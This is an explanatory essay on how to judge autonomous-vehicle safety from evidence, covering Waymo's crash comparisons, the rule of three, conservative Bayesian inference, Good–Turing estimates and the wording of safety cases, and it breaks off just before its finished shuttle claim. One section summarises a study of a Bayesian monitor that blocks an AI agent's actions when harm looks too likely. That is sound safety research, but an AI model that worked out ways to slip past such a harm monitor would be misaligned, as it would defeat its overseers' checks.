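By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes a comparison of its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference over 271.3 million miles |
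|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 fewer (95%) |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US companies must file with NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Even without this last correction, which a critic could dispute, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

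The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22% that covered crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

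The two comparisons differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes. They count different crashes over different periods, and the weighting by district may account for some of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers' rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this result came from only about 555,000 miles. At the study's average human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

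Two separate analyses support the large overall reduction, but the improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's predicted 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities it serves get little snow.

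A more basic limit is that the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. It would not count an injury to a cyclist hit by a driver swerving around a stopped robotaxi, or harm caused by a robotaxi delaying a fire engine. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 without hitting anyone, so this dangerous defect did not add to the injury rate. Koopman and Widen add that total harm can fall while risk shifts from one group of people to another.

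Waymo uses its safety case, not the comparison, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a crash rate for their vehicles. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

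### The rule of three

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if an event has not happened, statisticians can put an upper limit on its rate.

Let r be the probability of the event in any one mile. Assume that r stays the same and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of n miles without the event is then

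(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ exp(−rn)

A high rate would make a long clean record unlikely. The record has less than a 5% chance if exp(−rn) is below 0.05, which means that rn is above ln 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

r < 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If a delivery robot crosses 3,000 roads without a collision, the rule puts its collision rate below one in 1,000 crossings.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. US roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

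n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

At the time, this distance was far out of reach. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to Congress, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but to pass the test a fleet must also have no deaths over that distance. A fleet with the 2013 human death rate would have about three on average. Even a fleet with half that rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, so a fleet that fails may still be much safer than human drivers.

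"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an engineer has to state how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

### What engineers believed before the test

Engineers usually have reasons to trust a system before it goes on the road, but they rarely know enough to give a probability for every possible failure rate. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most one death in nine billion miles". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a form of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars that needs little more than such a statement. The method uses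 whichever set of prior beliefs compatible with the statement gives the least confidence in the safety claim being assessed.

Let t be the engineers' prior confidence that the failure rate is at most e. They then observe n miles without a failure and want to claim that the rate is at most b, where b is higher than e. A system with failure rate x completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises.

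The least favourable beliefs follow in two steps. A sceptic must assign probability t to rates of e or less, all of which would make the claim true. The sceptic puts all of it at e itself, where a clean record is least likely and so gives the claim the least support. The remaining probability, 1 − t, belongs to rates above e. The sceptic puts it just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives the worst-case confidence in the claim:

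t(1 − e)ⁿ / [ t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

In one of the cases that Zhao and colleagues work through, the company wants to claim that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so b is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. Its engineers are 90% confident that they have met a goal 100 times stricter, so e is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and t is 0.9. After 69 million miles without a death, (1 − e)ⁿ is about 0.993 and (1 − b)ⁿ is about 0.471. The worst-case confidence is

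(0.9 × 0.993) / (0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.471) ≈ 95%

This is a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But most of the confidence was there before the cars drove a mile. The engineers began with odds of 9 to 1 that they had met their goal, and the 69 million miles raised the odds for the claim only to 19 to 1. The distance required depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior confidence in the stricter goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
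|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A reviewer should therefore examine the prior confidence at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, the record of similar systems, or the verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. These are reasonable sources, but an interaction the engineers left out of their model will probably also be missing from their simulations and verification. The omission would raise t without making the car safer. The result is hypothesis-relative confidence, which holds given a stated set of hypotheses about the world and may be wrong if the truth lies outside that set.

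Under this formula, a clean record of any length cannot support a claim that the failure rate is lower than e, because the engineers' statement is compatible with a rate of exactly e. To make a stronger claim, a company needs further evidence that justifies a stronger prior belief.

### After a failure

Suppose the same company wants to claim a death rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. The formula requires about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles.

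The increase is so large because the death changes which beliefs are least favourable. A sceptic can now suppose that any system that met the engineers' goal would cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the analysis allows. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a system, so it is strong evidence that the system did not meet the goal. The lowest allowed rate hardly mattered before the death, but now it largely determines the result.

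The company must also record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a hazard or raising a false alarm. The paper compares an analyst who knows which failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

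As long as nothing fails, an analyst who knows the type of each failure and one who doesn't will reach the same confidence. After one failure, their results can differ enormously. If they have a lower limit for the total failure rate but none for each type of failure, a sceptic can believe that a good monitor would raise a few false alarms but never miss a hazard. Under that belief, a monitor that has missed a hazard can't be good, so the analyst who knows about the miss can't regain confidence, however many successes follow. The analyst who doesn't know the type of failure calculates that confidence will return after a finite number of successes.

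If the analysts also have a lower limit for each type of failure, the better-informed one can regain confidence, but may need about a thousand times as many successes as the other. Less detailed data can therefore make an analysis too optimistic, even when the analyst chooses the most cautious beliefs at every step. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the record allows and using the lowest result. The extreme figures come from beliefs that few engineers would hold, and the failure rates are per decision, with no conversion to miles. The results are still a good reason to reject a log that contains only "four failures" if the developer could have recorded the type of each.

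Sometimes the type of failure is hard to establish. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad treat the resulting labels as correct and leave the problem of labelling errors to later work.

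They do examine the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. A monitor may meet the same easy conditions for weeks and produce a long clean record even though it fails too often overall. If the analyst has some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. By then, a long run of easy conditions explains the clean record better than a reliable monitor does. Driving in different conditions, unlike more of the same driving, could show which explanation is right.

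### Separate estimates for each situation

A single failure rate also hides differences between situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a separate estimate for each situation. Engineers divide the operational design domain (ODD) by conditions. For example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight situations. They then count how often one component, such as a pedestrian detector, succeeds or fails in each situation. The component can run in shadow mode, where its outputs do not affect the car.

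If the car is only 70% sure that it is raining, the method adds 0.7 of each observation to the counts for rain and 0.3 to the counts for dry weather. It also measures how little data a situation has:

uncertainty = W / (number of observations + W)

W is usually the number of possible outcomes, which here is two, success and failure. The uncertainty is 1 before any observations and falls to 0.1 after 18 observations. Engineers can therefore distinguish a situation where the detector works well from one where nobody has tested it enough to know.

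The overall failure rate is an average of the failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In an invented example, a detector misses 10 of 9,900 pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 5 of 100 on rainy nights, for a pooled rate of 0.15%. The operator then extends its hours in a wetter city, where a fifth of the pedestrians its cars meet will be out on rainy nights. The expected miss rate rises to about 1.1%, seven times the pooled figure, even though the software is the same. An operator who knew only the pooled rate would have no reason to expect the increase.

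Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector trained on a large collection of driving images, and found that it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had concealed. But the method divides the data among many situations, leaving little for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each situation takes about 300 failure-free observations per situation, or more than 300,000 altogether, and some situations may hardly ever occur.

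The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so it would still hide a detector's trouble with yellow clothing unless clothing colour were one of the conditions.

### The chance that the next surprise is new

A developer can use operating records to estimate how often something will happen that has not happened before. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Count the events, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

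chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all events

To see why this works, suppose we remove one event from the record and treat it as the next to occur. It would be new only if its kind appeared exactly once in the full record. Repeating this for every event gives the share that would have been new.

Suppose a fleet's cars have asked for human help 400 times, and engineers have sorted the reasons into 90 kinds, 60 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about 60/400, or 15%. If the cars ask for help once every 10,000 miles, the fleet will meet a new kind of problem about once every 67,000 miles. If only four kinds had occurred once, the chance of a new kind at the next request would be about 1%.

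This estimate helps with a problem that Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrated with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and developers test it for a billion miles. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise they contain. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
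|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that testers see | All of them, about ten times each | About 1% of them |
| Kinds that testers see exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Close to zero | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Far more than a million miles | 1.01 million miles |

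If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developers can find and fix nearly all of them. If there are 100,000, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes improve the car by 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if the tail is heavy enough, driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make a car acceptably safe. The number of kinds seen only once can distinguish the two cases, but the failure rate alone cannot, because the number of surprises is the same in both.

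Koopman expects real roads to be closer to the second world. He argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car that has learned to recognise people, poles and stop signs may still confuse a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. In the second, it has to wait until the worker turns the sign. The possible combinations are practically unlimited, and they change as cities and customs do. More vehicles in more cities will also encounter more of them.

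This is a good reason to expect a heavy tail, but it does not show how much harm the tail causes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles already includes those that happened in rare situations. The rate can be low even if the tail is heavy, because a car may handle many new situations well enough. A heavy tail does make it hard to reduce the remaining risk by fixing one situation at a time, and the worst situations may be so rare that they have not yet occurred.

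Outsiders cannot determine from Waymo's published data how heavy the tail is. Waymo sorts injury crashes into groups such as "pedestrian" and "intersection". These groups are so broad that each contains at least two crashes, which would make the Good–Turing estimate zero. With narrow enough groups, every crash would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Developers should therefore decide how to sort events before they see the results, preferably by grouping those that the same fix would address.

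The log also has to contain the surprises. A car that confidently misreads a worker's stop sign does not request help, so its mistake may never be recorded. If a power cut strands 50 cars at once, analysts should count it as one event, because counting it as 50 would make the chance of something new look smaller than it is.

### New roads, new cities and new software

All of these methods assume that future driving will resemble past driving. The rule of three and conservative Bayesian inference assume a constant failure rate. Separate estimates assume a constant rate within each situation, and Good–Turing assumes that new surprises come from the same source as the old ones. Past mileage can't establish that future driving will be similar, so a developer has to argue for it separately whenever something changes.

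Operating experience supports less confidence when a system moves to a new type of road. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare, so it provides no direct evidence about freeway driving. Some skills, such as detecting other vehicles, probably carry over. But stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on a freeway, so a fallback with a good record on city streets needs new evidence there.

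Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a small doubt increases the driving needed in a new city. A company has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, where its engineers began with the 90% confidence described earlier. It wants to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers in city B. The distance it must drive in B depends on how sure it is that B is no more dangerous for its cars than A.

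| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Further miles without a death needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With a doubt of 20%, the company must drive more than twice as far in B as it did in A, because the engineers' strong prior belief was about A. More driving in A can even reduce confidence in the system's safety in B, because a sceptic can take an exceptionally good record in A as a sign that A is unusually easy.

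Waymo has some evidence that its performance carries over to new areas. Its injury crash rate in the five areas ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, and in each area it is at least 65% below the local human benchmark. This supports high confidence about its performance in another American city with similar streets and weather, but much less about a city with heavy snow, which none of the five areas has.

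A robotaxi service's crash record depends on its remote assistants as well as its software. Koopman describes current robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, because the assistants help when the software's confidence is low. If an operator doubles its fleet without hiring more assistants, cars may wait longer for help, and the old record may no longer apply, even on the same streets.

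Software updates are the hardest version of the problem because they are so frequent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions, since dividing them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. This is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, which is to measure the effect of the whole service so far, but the combined rate could hide the fact that the current version is worse than earlier ones.

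Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. Over that distance, a version would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and about 90 at the human rate. If a new version doubled Waymo's rate, the operator would expect about 32 crashes and would probably notice. If the rate rose by a quarter, the operator would expect 20, which is too close to 16 to distinguish the increase from chance. The version's mileage would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because even human drivers would average only about a quarter of a death over that distance.

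The calculation for a new city also works for new software, with the old version as A and the new one as B. The company then needs a reason to be 99% or 100% confident that the new version is no worse. One reason could be that a simple safety subsystem prevents most serious failures and has not changed, although its record may not apply if the new software puts the car in different kinds of dangerous situations. Another could be an analysis of which functions use the changed outputs. Such an analysis might have exposed Waymo's school-bus defect before release.

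## Word the claim so that it can be withdrawn

Evidence about one software version, season or city may not apply to the next, so a safety claim has to state what its evidence covers. "The system is safe" omits this. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider even "the system is adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, and break it into narrower claims. With a provisional claim, the operator also states in advance what would make it narrow or withdraw the claim.

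### A first wording

The shuttle bus from the braking example shows how to write such a claim, though all the figures here are invented. A dozen shuttles carry staff around a hospital campus at up to 30 km/h. From March to August, they drove 300,000 km with version 4.2 of their software and hit nothing. The operator wants to tell the hospital that the shuttles are safe.

The hospital needs to know which harm the operator means, how often it may happen, and where. A better wording is "With software version 4.2, the shuttles hit a person, vehicle or object on the campus loop less than once per 100,000 km," because observations can count against that claim.

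The evidence needs careful wording too. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a system that "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the evidence should state that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. The shuttle operator should likewise state that the 300,000 km are all the driving version 4.2 has done on the loop.

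Naming the version is harder when a product depends on someone else's AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may change the model and that the product's owner has no control over this. The owner then needs a contract that fixes the model version, or a way to detect a change, because otherwise the claim may describe a system that no longer exists.

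### Reasons to doubt the claim

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) words defeaters as "unless" clauses. For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. This wording is useful because it makes the writer look for an exception to a claim that already seems true.

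*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater by what they attack. Each type leads to a different change in the shuttle's safety case.

| Type | What it attacks | Example for the shuttle | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The shuttle stops within 10 metres, unless it is on the east ramp, which descends at 5%; with tyre grip of 0.36 it needs 11.4 metres there | Take the ramp out of the ODD |
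| Undermining | The evidence | The log shows no contacts, unless the contact sensor misses light ones | Compare the log with photographs that the depot takes of every shuttle each night |
| Undercutting | The reasoning step | A clean record predicts more clean driving, unless autumn is different; nobody has driven the loop with fallen leaves on it | End the claim on 30 September, or test on leaves |

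The undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact. The shuttles really did drive 300,000 km without a contact, but this is weak support for a claim about November. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" more broadly, to include evidence that is inadequate.)

Some engineers build the whole safety case out of defeaters. In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted this idea to safety cases as eliminative argumentation. The safety team lists the ways in which a claim could be false, the evidence could be unreliable or a step in the argument could be invalid, and tries to eliminate each one. It reports its progress as "x out of y", meaning that it has resolved x of the y defeaters it has identified.

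The shuttle's score of three out of three is less impressive than it looks, because a team that resolved 28 of 30 identified defeaters would score lower but probably know more about its system. The count is also easy to inflate. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that people writing an assurance case can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it. Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence at all. On one view, it only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the other, a claim that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. The second view seems right when the challenge could have succeeded, but it gives no reason to raise confidence after an easy challenge.

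Diemert and his co-authors interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One worked for an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is only one account from one organisation, but it suggests that arguing for a system and attacking that argument are different tasks. The interviewees also said they had no clear rule for when to stop looking.

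### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International offer a stopping rule in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases. They want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be too. Showing that the shuttle handles each hazard on a list doesn't prove that it handles all hazards unless the list is complete. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires a side-claim that the list is complete, which gives reviewers a written closed-world assumption to challenge.

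The team may stop when its decision is indefeasible, meaning that the team is confident no remaining doubt would change it. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a strict version of this rule, in which no new information could change the team's opinion, and a more realistic one, in which the team "cannot imagine any such information". But what a team can imagine depends on who is in it. Engineers who had never thought about lamp cords would easily have met the realistic standard for the household robot, even though it was about to pull over a pitcher.

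A team can leave a doubt unresolved if it has examined the doubt and deliberately accepted it. For example, the shuttle's operator might accept that a very soft contact, such as brushing against a coat, could leave no mark for the nightly photographs to show. Assurance 2.0 does not permit doubts that nobody knows about. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, indefeasibility is lost when such doubts may exist. Taken literally, this means that no case for a vehicle on a public road can be indefeasible.

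Bloomfield and Rushby's later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), partly explains why they set the standard so high. It mainly discusses conventional systems such as flight controls, whose workings and hazards developers can come close to understanding completely. They argue that a weaker standard would leave gaps that could hide a safety flaw. They also suggest that a diligent hazard analysis by an accepted method might be enough to support the claim that the hazard list is complete. That may be reasonable for a flight control computer, but for a shuttle among pedestrians, such an analysis shows that the team searched well, not that the list is complete, and the claim should be worded accordingly.

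They handle this better in an example in their 2020 paper. They list two sources of doubt about a statistical model and, because the list may be incomplete, add a third entry called "other doubts". The shuttle's claim needs the same entry.

### Cases with no open doubts on record

A safety case can look complete because its developers resolved every doubt or because they recorded none, and software for checking safety cases can make it hard to tell which.

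*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how the method's software, Clarissa/ASCE, should treat doubts. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A recorded doubt that nobody has investigated makes the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. This follows the open-world assumption, since the software does not dismiss a doubt merely because nobody has confirmed it.

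Unrecorded doubts get the opposite treatment. The software assumes that each reasoning step is sound unless someone has attached a defeater to it. In logic programming, where a computer works out what follows from a set of facts and rules, the rule for an ordinary step is roughly:

parent claim :- subclaims, side-claims, -defeater

The sign ":-" means "is true if", and "-defeater" requires proof that the defeater is false. If nobody has recorded a defeater, the last condition disappears. A team that never looked for doubts will therefore get the same result as a team that found and refuted twenty. This is a closed-world inference about the case itself, because it assumes that no open defeater exists if none is on record. In their taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues list this kind of reasoning as the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. Their example is the conclusion that a battery is healthy because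 it has never had a fault.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic-programming system with two kinds of negation. Strict negation requires proof that a statement is false. Negation as failure treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it, much as Reiter's closed-world rule did for databases. Negation as failure can make a check more cautious. In an assurance case for a drone autopilot, for example, one rule required every assessment to be complete, and the program reported a gap because the case did not establish that the security assessment was complete.

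If the program treats unrecorded evidence as nonexistent, somebody has to do more work, but if it treats unrecorded doubts as nonexistent, the case passes. The completeness check also covers only the objects, properties and environments that the authors have listed. If they had left the security assessment off the list, the program would not have reported it missing.

Developers could fix part of this by adding a condition that somebody has to renew:

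parent claim :- subclaims, side-claims, -defeater, search in date

Here "search in date" is a fact that someone outside the author's team enters after looking for defeaters. It expires after a set time or when there is a new release. Without it, the top claim is unsupported. This condition cannot show that the search found every defeater, but an empty list of doubts would no longer be enough to pass.

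### A place for "none of these"

The same problem arises when engineers express their confidence as a number. Suppose the shuttle team considers two hypotheses:

- **H₁:** The shuttles perform as the tests suggest and hit something once per million km. The claim, C, is true.
- **H₂:** The shuttles are slow to detect overtaking cyclists and hit something once per 50,000 km. The claim is false.

Before the driving began, the team gave H₁ a probability of 70% and H₂ 30%. The evidence, E, is 300,000 km without a contact. Its probability is exp(−0.3), or about 0.741, under H₁ and exp(−6), or about 0.0025, under H₂. Confidence in the claim is then

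(0.7 × 0.741) / (0.7 × 0.741 + 0.3 × 0.0025) ≈ 99.9%

This figure is correct if either H₁ or H₂ is true. To allow for other possibilities, the team has to add a catch-all hypothesis, H₀, meaning "none of these":

P(C | E) = Σ P(C | Hᵢ, E) · P(Hᵢ | E) + P(C | H₀, E) · P(H₀ | E)

The sum runs over the listed hypotheses. The probability of each one after the driving is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ) / [ Σ P(E | Hⱼ) · P(Hⱼ) + P(E | H₀) · P(H₀) ]

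Nobody can calculate P(E | H₀), the probability of a clean record if "none of these" is true, because H₀ doesn't predict how often the shuttles will hit something, as H₁ and H₂ do. The probability could be close to 1. For example, if a building site opens beside the loop in September and its lorries confuse the shuttles, the record from March to August would still be clean.

The team can still calculate the lowest possible confidence by using the least favourable beliefs, as conservative Bayesian inference does. The team assumes that under H₀ a clean record was certain but the claim about future driving is false. The two listed hypotheses still split the remaining prior probability 70:30.

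| Probability of H₀ before the driving | Lowest confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 82.3% |

The highest possible confidence is 99.9% in every row. If the hospital requires 95%, the decision depends on whether the catch-all should be above or below about 2.6%, which no one can determine from the driving record. More of the same driving would not help. With a catch-all of 5%, another 300,000 clean kilometres would reduce the lowest confidence from 91% to 88%. This is because even a good shuttle becomes less likely to have a perfect record as the distance grows, while a hazard that starts in September would leave any summer record clean.

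The team can justify a smaller catch-all with different kinds of evidence, such as a full year of driving or a search by new analysts that finds nothing serious. It can also bar other traffic from the loop, which would rule out many unlisted hazards at once. None of this produces an exact probability for H₀, so it is more honest to report the 99.9% as hypothesis-relative, together with the 2.6% threshold at which the decision would change, than to combine them into one figure.

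The catch-all also limits a measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The measure is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), so evidence scores well if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Between H₁ and H₂ the ratio is about 300, which is strong evidence. But "not C" includes every unlisted way for the claim to be false, so this ratio is hypothesis-relative too.

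### Bayesian limits on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses several hypotheses more cautiously. Its goal is a program that can block an AI agent's action if the action is too likely to cause harm, even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it always uses the highest estimate, it will be safe, but a member with an absurd theory can block everything. They therefore discard theories that the data have made implausible and use the highest estimate among the rest.

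More exactly, they rank the theories from most to least probable given the data. A theory stays in the set S if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the theories in S

With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds at every step, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The data need not be independent samples. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the developers want the limit to hold with 95% probability. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the program has to consider some very unlikely theories.

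This caution can reduce what the agent earns. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. When α was close to 0, the program rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When α was close to 1, the program rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At high values of α, the program usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

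The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. The experiment met this condition because the agent started with all 1,024 possible payout rules. If the true theory is not on the list and the data are independent samples, the probability moves towards the listed theories that best match the data, which can still be wrong about harm. For the shuttle, H₁ would match a clean summer very well even if the September building site made it badly wrong. The catch-all cannot be included in S because it gives no probability of harm to compare.

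Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and list as an open problem how to avoid needing one theory that is right about everything. Their method is a good way to choose among hypotheses already written down. A developer who uses it still has to state separately how likely all those hypotheses are to be wrong.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

The shuttle calculation uses one kind of evidence. A full safety case may combine more than a hundred items, including test reports, reviews and design documents. Researchers have proposed many ways to score each item numerically and calculate the confidence in the top claim from those scores.

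Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 of these methods in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities along a diagram of the argument, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. They found that every method could produce implausible results when they slightly changed the worked examples its inventors had published. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

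Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use probability both to measure confidence in an argument and to detect whether the argument makes sense, and that probability is poorly suited to the second task. Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first and calculates a probability only for arguments that pass. It multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim if the claims are independent. Otherwise, it can add up the doubts, which gives a more cautious answer. Separating the two tasks is sensible, but as of 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

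*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents each judgement as a mixture of belief, disbelief and uncertainty rather than as a single number. In its worked example, reducing confidence in one assumption also reduced confidence in the top claim. A sound method should behave this way, but one example cannot show that the numbers are accurate.

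Another objection is the amount of work. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how much work three methods would take for an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence, close to the average size of six published cases. One of the methods, Certus, is their own and uses verbal levels of belief, such as "skeptical" and "certain".

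| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

Two to four working days is a reasonable amount of work for a vehicle that carries passengers. But the estimate assumes that engineers need five minutes for each judgement about evidence, a figure that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition. At 30 minutes per judgement, the Bayesian network would take about 69 hours instead of 14. A developer who releases software every few weeks would also have to revisit many of the judgements with each release.

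Graydon and Holloway's objection still applies even if the work takes only two days, but it has less force against numbers that come from counting something. The probability of 300,000 clean kilometres at a given contact rate has a definite meaning, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A score of 0.9 for "the hazard analysis was thorough" has no comparable basis. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a developer who needs an explicit probability put it in the claim and support it with its own evidence. The shuttle's operator does this by claiming a contact rate, and gives no overall score for the argument.

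### The finished claim

After these changes, the operator can replace "the shuttles are safe" with the following.

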